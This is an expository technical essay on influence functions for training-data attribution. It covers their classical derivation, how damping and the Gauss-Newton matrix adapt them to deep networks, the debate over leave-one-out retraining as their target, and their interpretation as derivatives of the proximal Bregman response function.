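# Influence functions as approximations to the proximal Bregman response function

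## How influence functions are derived, and where deep networks break the derivation

Influence functions estimate how a fitted model would change if one of its data points were given slightly more or less weight. They come from robust statistics, which studies how much a few observations can change an estimate. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians mostly applied them to linear models and very small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to modern machine learning, where they are used for training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contribute to a model's behaviour.

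In one example, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, deliberately leaving only four children in the training data, three of whom had returned. As a result, the model kept getting children wrong. The cause was not obvious from the learned coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

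The direct way to measure how each training example affects a model is to delete the example, retrain and compare the results, repeating this for every example. An influence function instead estimates the effect with a formula evaluated at the already trained model. For simple models, the formula follows from a short calculus derivation. For neural networks, that derivation fails, so practitioners modify the formula, and the modified version often disagrees with actual retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that it nonetheless approximates the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly how the network responds to reweighting a training example if it has to stay close to its current predictions and weights.

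### The classical formula

Take $N$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$ and a model whose parameters form a vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimize the average training loss (any regularization term goes into $L$):

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta).$$

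Now pick one example $z$ and upweight it by $\epsilon$, which means adding $\epsilon$ times its loss to the average. The best parameters then depend on $\epsilon$, and the map from $\epsilon$ to those parameters is the response function:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to putting a second copy of $z$ in the training set. Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ cancels the share that $z$ already has, and so removes it. (The remaining sum still carries a factor $1/N$ where $1/(N-1)$ would be proper, but a constant factor does not move the minimum.)

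Computing $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ exactly would require retraining. Its slope at $\epsilon = 0$ does not. At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so for every $\epsilon$ near zero

$$\nabla R(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this identity with respect to $\epsilon$, and remembering that $\theta^\star$ itself moves, gives

$$\left[\nabla^2 R(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\theta^\star(\epsilon))\right]\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

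At $\epsilon = 0$ the second term in the bracket drops out. Write $H$ for the Hessian, the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\theta^\star$. Solving for the slope yields the classical influence function:

$$\left.\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

The derivation assumes that there is a smooth curve $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$ to differentiate. The implicit function theorem justifies this assumption if the gradient of the reweighted loss varies smoothly in $\theta$ and $\epsilon$, equals zero at $(\theta^\star, 0)$, and has an invertible derivative $H$ with respect to $\theta$ there. Under these conditions, exactly one smooth curve of solutions passes through that point.

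The gradient of $L(z,\theta)$ points towards higher loss on $z$, so giving $z$ more weight pushes the parameters the other way. The inverse Hessian then rescales this push, making it large in directions where the average training loss is nearly flat and small where the loss curves sharply.

For example, suppose we fit a single parameter $\theta$ to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss is half the squared distance. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, so the influence of the 10 is $10 - 4 = 6$. The predicted change in $\theta$ from removing the 10 is $-\tfrac{1}{5} \times 6 = -1.2$. The true change is $-1.5$, since the mean of the other four numbers is 2.5. The prediction falls short because it approximates a curved response function with a straight line. In this example, the error shrinks as $N$ grows, because each point has less weight.

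Nobody can make much of a list of changes in a million parameters, so in practice one picks a measurement $f(\theta)$, a single number whose change one wants to attribute. It might be the loss on a test example or the log-probability of a sentence that a language model produced. The chain rule carries the influence over:

$$\left.\frac{d f(\theta^\star(\epsilon))}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

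If $f$ is a test loss, a negative value means extra weight on $z$ lowers that loss, so $z$ is helpful. Multiplying by $-1/N$ gives the predicted change in $f$ from removing $z$ from the training set.

Sign conventions vary in the literature. Here a positive $\epsilon$ always means more weight, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ means removal. Bae and colleagues downweight: they subtract $\epsilon$ times the loss, so removal is $\epsilon = +1/N$ and their formula has no minus sign in front of the inverse Hessian. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, upweight, and describe the effect as that of adding an example. The choice doesn't matter for the first-order prediction, which is linear in $\epsilon$ and so gives adding and removing an example equal and opposite effects. With actual retraining, the two effects can differ in size. In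 the example above, adding a second copy of the 10 moves the mean by $+1$ and deleting the 10 moves it by $-1.5$, while the formula predicts $+1.2$ and $-1.2$.

The inverse Hessian takes far more computation than any other part of the formula, but leaving it out and comparing only gradients gives misleading results. Koh and Liang tried this with a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for classifying a test 7 and every training 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative. In fact, many of the harmful images were 7s. For a logistic regression over all ten digits (55,000 images, 7,840 parameters), the full formula's predicted changes in test loss closely matched the changes they measured by deleting examples and retraining.

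### What deep networks violate

Regularized logistic regression meets every condition of the derivation. Its loss surface is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum that a standard optimizer can reach. The Hessian there is positive definite, meaning that its eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) are all positive and the surface curves upward in every direction. Deep networks can violate each of these conditions.

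The first assumption to fail is that the optimum is unique. An overparameterized network has more parameters than training examples, so typically many settings fit the data equally well. For example, if a model predicts $a + b$ and the training set only requires the prediction to equal 1, every point on the line $a + b = 1$ is a perfect solution. The "arg min" in the definition of the response function is then a set of parameters, and the point that retraining reaches depends on the initialization and the optimizer. Bae and colleagues note that for quadratic losses, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest its starting point. So the optimal parameters have no single response to $\epsilon$ unless the training procedure is also specified.

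The same valley also makes the Hessian impossible to invert. The loss is constant along the valley floor, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Eigenvalues slightly above zero are nearly as bad in practice, because their inverses are very large and amplify small errors in the gradient.

Negative eigenvalues, which can appear when training has not reached a minimum, can give the predicted influence the wrong sign. When the measurement is the loss on $z$ itself, the formula gives $-\nabla L^\top H^{-1} \nabla L$. If $H$ is positive definite, this is negative for any nonzero gradient, so giving an example more weight lowers its loss. If $H$ has a negative eigenvalue and the gradient lies mostly along that direction, the formula instead predicts that more weight raises the loss. That prediction describes a saddle point or a maximum, which training does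 not aim to reach.

The derivation also assumes that training has converged, but people often stop training neural networks early to save computing time or avoid overfitting. Let $\theta^s$ be the final parameters, converged or not. If $\theta^s$ is not a minimum, the average training loss has a nonzero gradient $g$ there, so the first line of the derivation, which sets the gradient to zero, is false.

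Koh and Liang offer a partial rescue for this last case. Suppose that, starting from $\theta^s$, one upweights $z$ and takes a single Newton step, the jump to the lowest point of the local quadratic approximation. To first order the jump is

$$-H^{-1}\left(g + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta^s)\right).$$

The part with $g$ reflects unfinished training and is the same for every example. The rest is $\epsilon$ times the usual influence formula. So near a minimum, the formula still isolates the contribution of $z$ and can be used to compare examples. This argument is sensible, but the estimate now describes the difference between two hypothetical Newton steps, and it still requires an invertible Hessian.

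The derivation also assumes that second derivatives exist and are informative. Koh and Liang tested a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a kink. The second derivative is zero on either side of the kink, so it holds no information about how close an example is to it, and the influence estimates were far too large. Replacing the kink with a slightly rounded corner, without retraining the model, raised the correlation between the estimates and the results of actual retraining to 0.95. Many neural networks have similar kinks in their activation functions, but this problem seems repairable and is less fundamental than the other failures.

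### Damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian

The simplest repair is damping, which means inverting $H + \lambda I$ instead of $H$, for some constant $\lambda > 0$. This raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes them all positive. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$ to the loss for moving away from the current parameters $\theta^s$. In directions where the loss was flat, it now curves upward from $\theta^s$.

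Koh and Liang used a damping term of $\lambda = 0.01$ on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters. After 500,000 iterations, the network had not converged (another 500,000 took the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12) and its Hessian was not positive definite. For the 100 most influential examples, the damped estimates still had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of deleting an example and continuing to train from the existing weights. But the network was tiny, and the estimates were often much less accurate in later tests on deeper networks.

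Besides solving a numerical problem, damping shrinks the contribution of nearly flat directions. Along a direction with eigenvalue $h$, the damped formula divides the gradient by $h + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, damping barely changes the contribution of a direction with curvature 1, but reduces that of a direction with curvature 0.0001 by a factor of about 100. An overparameterized network can have many nearly flat directions, so the choice of $\lambda$ can have a large effect on the scores.

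The second repair replaces the Hessian itself. A network's loss on one example is a composition: parameters produce outputs $y$, and outputs produce a loss. Differentiating twice gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2_\theta L = J^\top H_y J + \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_k}\,\nabla^2_\theta y_k.$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_y$ is the Hessian of the loss in the outputs. The first term is the curvature of the loss function, seen through a network treated as linear. The second comes from the bending of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ keeps the first term and throws the second away:

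$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^\top H_i J_i,$$

where $J_i$ and $H_i$ are the values of $J$ and $H_y$ at training example $i$. Martens, in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), notes that one reaches the same matrix by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current parameters before differentiating.

What this buys is a guarantee about signs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the argument in a line. For any direction $v$ in parameter space,

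$$v^\top G v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (J_i v)^\top H_i (J_i v) \ge 0.$$

The vector $J_i v$ is the shift in the outputs on example $i$ when the parameters move along $v$, and each summand is the curvature of the loss along that shift. This curvature is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are. The summand is the squared length of the shift for half the squared error, and the variance of the shift under the softmax probabilities for cross-entropy. The loss does not have to be convex in the parameters, and for a deep network it almost never is. Any negative curvature comes from the term that $G$ omits.

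Positive semidefinite still allows zeros, though. Each training example can add only as many independent directions to $G$ as the network has outputs, so a network with more parameters than training outputs in total has a singular $G$, a point that comes up in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2019). The usual practice therefore combines both repairs. $G + \lambda I$ is positive definite for every $\lambda > 0$, and the estimated effect on the parameters of upweighting $z$ by $\epsilon$ becomes

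$$-\epsilon\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

The omitted term vanishes if the outputs are linear in the parameters or if the model fits the data perfectly, but a deep network trained with early stopping meets neither condition. A perfect fit removes the term because the slopes $\partial L/\partial y_k$ are then zero, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) points out for the least-squares case.

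Researchers borrowed $G$ from optimization, where it was adopted mostly because it worked well. *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning* (2011) reported that $G$ had less theoretical justification than an alternative matrix built from the training gradients, but seemed to work better on neural networks. That is a good reason to use $G$ in an optimizer, where a poor curvature matrix may add some extra steps, but a weaker reason to use it in attribution, where the inverse matrix is part of the answer and there are no later steps to correct the first one.

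There remains the cost. The matrix has $d^2$ entries and inverting it takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, so for a network with millions of parameters one needs an iterative solver that only ever multiplies the matrix by a vector. LiSSA, the method that Koh and Liang favoured, starts from a vector $v$ and repeatedly applies

$$r \leftarrow v + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde{G} + \lambda I)\right) r,$$

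where $\tilde{G}$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch of data and $\alpha$ is a small constant; after enough rounds, $\alpha r$ approximates $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}v$. Grosse and colleagues, who replaced LiSSA with a cheaper layerwise approximation called EK-FAC, put the requirement at often thousands of rounds, each at least as expensive as computing a gradient. Fortunately the matrix is symmetric, so one can run the solver once on the gradient of the measurement and then take a dot product with the gradient of each training example.

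With these modifications, the formula gives a score for practically any network at any stage of training, but what the score predicts is much less clear than it was for logistic regression. There, the score was the slope of a response function that could be traced by retraining. For a deep network, there may be no single response function, $\theta^s$ need not minimize the training loss, $G$ is not in general the Hessian of that loss, and someone has to choose $\lambda$. Bae and colleagues used 0.001 for most of their networks and 0.01 for a small language model. Two researchers who choose different values will get different scores for the same network. They can't settle who is right by comparing their scores with the undamped answer, because the undamped matrix may have no inverse, and the classical derivation doesn't identify an experiment that would settle it.

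## The case for leave-one-out retraining as the target

Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's effect directly, by deleting the example and retraining the model. Statisticians used it long before deep learning. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces it to 1982 work by Cook and Weisberg, who called it case deletion diagnostics. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, describe it as the standard measure of how much a data point matters. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, still define influence functions as estimates of it, though they note that researchers increasingly question this target.

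Let $\theta_{-z}$ be the parameters that the same training procedure produces when $z$ is missing from the data. Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ in the damped influence formula gives a prediction of how the measurement $f$ will change:

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta^s) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

The left-hand side depends only on the data, the training procedure and the measurement, while the right-hand side also changes if someone picks another $\lambda$, swaps $G$ for the full Hessian or stops the iterative solver early. So two researchers who disagree about damping can remove some examples, retrain, and see whose predictions were closer. The left-hand side doesn't need gradients, so it is as well defined for a decision tree as for a neural network. If training is deterministic, $N+1$ training runs give the exact effect of removing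 each example.

### What people want to know

Koh and Liang started by asking how a model's predictions would change if it were trained without a given training point. On this view, the influence function formula is just a way to estimate that change, which people already wanted to know, with less computation than retraining.

People have practical reasons to want to know how a model would change if it were retrained without certain data. Someone debugging a model suspects a few training examples and plans to delete them and retrain. Someone pricing data wants to know how much worse the model would be without a contributor's data. Someone who asks a company to delete their record presumably wants the model that the company would have trained without it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) likewise describes attribution as typically a prediction about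 removal, and lists debugging, dataset curation and data valuation among its uses.

Several of Koh and Liang's own demonstrations rely on retraining or removal. In one, they used influence scores to make tiny, invisible changes to training images, so that a classifier of dogs and fish would get a chosen test image wrong. An attack like this only counts as a success if the retrained model makes the mistake. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough for 335 of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly. (They retrained only the top layer of the network, which amounts to logistic regression, so this was an easy case.)

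In another experiment, they flipped 10% of the labels in a spam training set of 4,147 emails, then looked for the mislabelled ones by estimating how badly the model would do on each email if that email had been left out of training. Checking emails in order of this estimate repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going by training loss or at random.

Retraining also guards against explanations that merely look right. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) distinguish explanations that people find convincing from ones that are faithful to the model. They argue that influence functions are faithful when they correctly predict what the model would have done without certain data. For a photograph of a kit fox, the training images with the highest influence scores included a red wolf, a basenji and a dingo, which on their own would have made the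 scores look convincing, but also an iguana and an African elephant. When the researchers removed the top-scoring images and retrained, the scores had almost no correlation with the measured effects.

### The tests by Basu, Pope and Feizi

Koh and Liang tested their estimates on only one tiny neural network trained in full. Basu and colleagues tested whether the good result would hold for other networks, up to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters. They mainly used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the training examples in the same order as retraining does, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

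To save computing time, they removed an example and continued training from the trained weights, as Koh and Liang did. This is called a warm start, whereas a cold start retrains from the original initialization. They compared the two, found that the resulting parameters and correlations were similar, and treated the warm start as a good approximation.

They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four features each, because they could compute the exact Hessian for a network that small. They trained for 60,000 steps, then for another 7,500 after removing each example. With one hidden layer of five units and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay it was 0.51, and the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower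 correlations. The solver didn't cause these drops, since an approximate inverse gave only slightly lower correlations than the exact one, although the difference grew with depth.

Basu and colleagues also tested MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each test image, they removed the 40 training examples with the highest estimated influence one at a time, retraining after each removal for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss. "No decay" marks results for the highest-loss image with a network trained without weight decay.

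| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
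| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Agreement mostly gets worse down the table, as the networks get deeper. It also varies a lot with the test image. Even for the small CNN, the correlation ranged from 0.92 to 0.38 across test images, and it dropped when the removed training examples had middling scores instead of top-ranked ones. So an estimate might identify the few most influential examples well but rank the rest poorly.

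The effect of weight decay is less consistent. It improved the agreement between influence estimates and retraining for every network on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 three of the five networks showed better agreement without it. Basu and colleagues claim only that weight decay is important for certain architectures and datasets, which seems right.

Results were poor on larger datasets. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the rank correlation was 0.11. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, they picked two test images and removed the 50 top-scoring training images for each, one at a time. The correlations were below 0.15. They concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile and often wrong, and called for better estimators.

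Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. On larger datasets they also saw agreement fall sharply as networks grew, but they suspect that the validation method is partly responsible. They show two sets of estimates with the same rank correlation of 0.85, one close to the retraining results and the other far off. They also note that nobody had shown warm-start retraining to be a valid substitute for retraining from scratch on large datasets. On MNIST, the test loss jumped around during retraining, which suggests that the network was leaving its minimum. But someone who wants to know the effect of retraining can accept all of these criticisms as reasons to retrain more carefully.

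### Improve the estimator or change the target?

Bae and colleagues proposed the proximal Bregman response function in reply to Basu and colleagues, who had found a mismatch between influence estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining. Bae and colleagues found the same mismatch in their own tests, but they deny that it makes the estimates wrong.

A defender of leave-one-out retraining can answer that if an estimator misses its stated quantity, we should improve the estimator rather than choose another quantity for it. One can always find something that a bad estimator measures well. For example, a bathroom scale that sticks at 80 kilograms accurately measures the smaller of one's weight and 80 kilograms, but that is no reason to use it.

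A concern about the proximal Bregman response is that it depends on the damping constant $\lambda$, which sets how strongly the network is held to its current weights. Two researchers who choose different values are estimating different responses, and both could be right. They could have found out by retraining which value gave better predictions. Also, people who delete an example and retrain don't usually hold the network to its current weights.

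There is also precedent for improving the estimator. Koh and Liang smoothed the kink in the support vector machine's loss. They knew the original scores were too large only because they had retraining results to compare them with.

The standard influence formula scores a group of training examples by adding up its members' individual scores, but the effects of retraining aren't additive. If two examples are near-duplicates, deleting either one may change very little, while deleting both changes a lot. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) keeps the exact effect of retraining without the group as its target and changes the approximation to capture these interactions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that differentiating through the training run tends to work better than influence functions but takes more compute. So the estimates can be improved, though it's unclear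 how much a method that is practical for large networks could improve them.

Bae and colleagues object to retraining itself. If a network hasn't converged, training it further will change it no matter which example is missing. When Basu and colleagues trained an ImageNet network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes like these could easily be much larger than the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. Bae and colleagues regard the extra training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining to the extent that this nuisance explains why the two disagree. But a simpler fix is to train for the same number of extra steps on the full dataset and use the resulting network as the baseline.

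Noise is a harder problem, because two training runs on the same data usually produce different models. The initialization and the order of the data are random, and removing one example often changes the model less than this randomness does. One example's share of the training loss is 1/150 on Iris but only 1/60,000 on MNIST. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that the noise often hides the influence of a single example, though there are rare exceptions. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) makes the fair complaint that a gold standard which depends on the random seed is not an objective way to evaluate estimators. The usual remedy is to retrain many times and average, which gives the average treatment effect of removing the example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse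 Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls this principled, but warns that a stable estimate may take an extremely large number of runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. In *LoRIF* (2026), a test of 50 removals from a training set of 1,024 text sequences took 2,550 runs, even though the runs with and without an example shared the same initialization and data order. Removing whole groups gives a clearer signal, but it no longer isolates one example. Averaging also changes the question slightly, since it measures the effect on the models that the procedure tends to produce, while someone debugging usually needs to explain one particular model.

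## The case for the proximal Bregman response: definition and derivation

To explain a particular trained network, we need an experiment that starts from that network. The classical derivation doesn't supply one for a typical deep network, so Bae and colleagues changed the objective. Their proximal Bregman objective (PBO) has its minimum at $\theta^s$ by construction. When an example gains or loses weight, the minimum starts to move in exactly the direction and at the rate that the formula gives. They build the PBO from the ordinary training objective by adding a penalty to account for damping and replacing the training loss to account for unfinished training.

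### Damping as a penalty on distance

For a network that has converged to a minimum $\theta^\star$, the distance penalty that corresponds to damping gives the response

$$\theta_{\text{prox}}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^\star\|^2.$$

The penalty has zero gradient at $\theta^\star$, so $\theta^\star$ is still the solution at $\epsilon = 0$. The derivative of the solution with respect to $\epsilon$ at that point is $-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star)$, the damped influence function. Damping therefore gives the response of a network trained with a penalty for moving away from its current weights.

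The penalty also selects one solution when the loss alone allows many. If the earlier model that predicts $a+b$ starts at $a = b = 0.5$, and reweighting an example makes 1.1 the best prediction, every point on the line $a+b = 1.1$ fits equally well. With a small $\lambda$, the penalized solution is close to $a = b = 0.55$, the point on the line nearest the starting point. Bae and colleagues also note that for quadratic losses, stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to such a penalty. The penalized response therefore resembles the result of a limited number of training steps from the current weights.

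The penalty doesn't help with unfinished training, though. If $\theta^s$ is not a minimum, the remaining gradient $g$ of the training loss would move the parameters even without any reweighting.

### Replacing the training loss

We could cancel the gradient by subtracting $g^\top\theta$ from the training loss, which would make $\theta^s$ a stationary point. But subtracting a linear function doesn't change the Hessian $H$, so $\theta^s$ could be a saddle point.

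Bae and colleagues make the subtraction in the network's outputs instead. Write $y_i(\theta)$ for the outputs on training example $i$, $y_i^s$ for the outputs at $\theta^s$, and $\ell_i(y)$ for the loss on that example as a function of the outputs, so that $L(z_i,\theta) = \ell_i(y_i(\theta))$. The Bregman divergence is the gap between the loss and its tangent at $y_i^s$:

$$D_i(y, y_i^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y_i^s) - \nabla\ell_i(y_i^s)^\top (y - y_i^s).$$

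If the loss is convex in the outputs, it never lies below its tangent, so the divergence is never negative. The divergence is zero at $y = y_i^s$.

Putting the divergence in place of each training loss gives the PBO:

$$Q(\theta,\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(y_i(\theta), y_i^s\big) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the map from $\epsilon$ to its minimizer:

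$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; Q(\theta,\epsilon).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$, only the divergences and the distance penalty remain. Both are zero at $\theta^s$, and the penalty is positive everywhere else, so $\theta^s is the unique global minimum no matter how early training stopped. Grosse and colleagues describe the result as staying close to $\theta^s$ in both function space and weight space. The divergences discourage changes to the predictions on the training data, and the penalty discourages changes to the weights.

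Weight decay depends on the weights, not the outputs, so it needs a small adjustment. Subtracting the tangent at $\theta^s$ from a term $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ leaves $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$, which has the same form as the distance penalty and so adds $c$ to $\lambda$.

### Training a network on its own predictions

For the two most common losses, the divergence has a familiar form. Take squared error, written with a factor of one half, $\ell(y) = \tfrac12\|y-t\|^2$, where $t$ is the target. Its gradient at $y^s$ is $y^s - t$. Writing $y - t$ as $(y-y^s)+(y^s-t)$ and expanding the square gives

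$$\ell(y) = \tfrac12\|y-y^s\|^2 + (y^s-t)^\top(y-y^s) + \tfrac12\|y^s-t\|^2.$$

The last two terms are the tangent, so subtracting them leaves

$$D(y,y^s) = \tfrac12\|y-y^s\|^2.$$

The divergence is half the squared change in the outputs, and the target has disappeared.

For a classifier with a softmax output and cross-entropy loss, let $A(y) = \log\sum_k e^{y_k}$. The loss is $\ell(y) = A(y) - t^\top y$, where $t$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The part containing $t$ is linear in $y$, so subtracting the tangent removes it. The gradient of $A$ is the vector of predicted probabilities $p$, which leaves

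$$D(y,y^s) = A(y) - A(y^s) - \sum_k p^s_k\,(y_k - y^s_k).$$

Since $\log p_k = y_k - A(y)$ and the probabilities $p^s_k$ sum to 1, this equals

$$D(y,y^s) = \sum_k p^s_k \log\frac{p^s_k}{p_k} = \mathrm{KL}(p^s\,\|\,p),$$

the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

In both cases, minimizing the PBO at $\epsilon = 0$ amounts to training the network on its own predictions. Bae and colleagues describe the first term as the training error on a dataset in which soft targets, taken from the predictions of $\theta^s$, replace the original labels. (For cross-entropy the two differ by a constant, the entropy of $p^s$, which doesn't affect the minimum.)

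Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.7. Raising that probability to 0.8 lowers the ordinary loss from 0.36 to 0.22. The divergence, however, is smallest when the probability stays at 0.7, and rises from zero to 0.028 at 0.8 and to 0.022 at 0.6. The original labels still matter, but only through their effect on $\theta^s$ and through the loss on the reweighted example $z$, which uses its real label.

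### Deriving the influence formula

The slope of the PBRF follows from the same steps as the classical derivation, with one extra calculation. By the chain rule, the gradient of a divergence with respect to the parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta D_i = J_i(\theta)^\top\left[\nabla\ell_i(y_i(\theta)) - \nabla\ell_i(y_i^s)\right],$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of the outputs on example $i$. Differentiating again gives two terms, as it did for the ordinary loss:

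$$\nabla^2_\theta D_i = J_i^\top H_i J_i + \sum_k\left[\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial y_k}(y_i(\theta)) - \frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial y_k}(y_i^s)\right]\nabla^2_\theta\, y_{i,k}(\theta).$$

In one term of the ordinary Hessian, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs multiplies the second derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. In the Hessian of the Bregman divergence, the multiplier is instead the difference between the loss gradients at the new outputs and at the outputs of $\theta^s$. This difference is zero at $\theta = \theta^s$, so the term vanishes for every example, however badly the network fits it. Averaging the remaining term over the training set gives exactly $G$, and the distance penalty adds $\lambda I$.

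Now let $\epsilon$ vary. The gradient of the PBO is zero along the response:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_\theta D_i(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \lambda(\hat\theta-\theta^s) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

$$\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla^2_\theta D_i(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta) + \lambda I\right]\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0.$$

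At $\epsilon = 0$ we have $\hat\theta = \theta^s$, and the bracket becomes $G+\lambda I$, which is invertible, so

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

Practitioners were already using this formula, and the chain rule extends it to any measurement as before. The implicit function theorem requires outputs and losses with continuous second derivatives near $\theta^s$. Networks with ReLU units, such as the multilayer perceptrons that Bae and colleagues tested, have kinks where this condition fails. The slope still exists if no training example sits exactly on a kink at $\theta^s$, but a larger change in the parameters may cross some kinks.

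A network with one parameter shows how different $G$ and $H$ can be. Let the output be $y = \theta^2$, and let the only training example have target 4. Suppose training stopped at $\theta^s = 1$. The loss is $\tfrac12(\theta^2-4)^2$, and its second derivative, $6\theta^2-8$, is $-2$ at $\theta^s$. The divergence is $\tfrac12(\theta^2-1)^2$, and its second derivative, $6\theta^2-2$, is 4. The Jacobian is $2\theta^s = 2$, so $G = 2^2 = 4$. The gradient of the loss is $-6$. Without damping, the formula with $H$ gives a slope of $-3$, which predicts that more weight on the example lowers $\theta$ and moves the output away from the target. With $G$, the slope is $+1.5$, which moves the output towards the target.

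### Whether G is an approximation

Most descriptions treat $G$ as a substitute for the Hessian. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* calls it a natural surrogate when one has to invert a curvature matrix, because $G$ discards the term that can be indefinite. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) also notes that Gauss-Newton drops the residual-weighted curvature of the model's output.

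Those descriptions are correct for the training loss. For the PBO, the term that would be dropped is already zero, because the residuals that weight the curvature are zero at $\theta^s$. Barez and colleagues accordingly call the formula with $G+\lambda I$ the exact derivative of the PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026), which uses influence scores to decide which examples to steer a language model towards, also describes it as exact. This answers the worry about borrowing $G$ from optimization, because $G$ is the correct matrix when the PBRF is the target, and substituting the full Hessian of the training loss would introduce an error.

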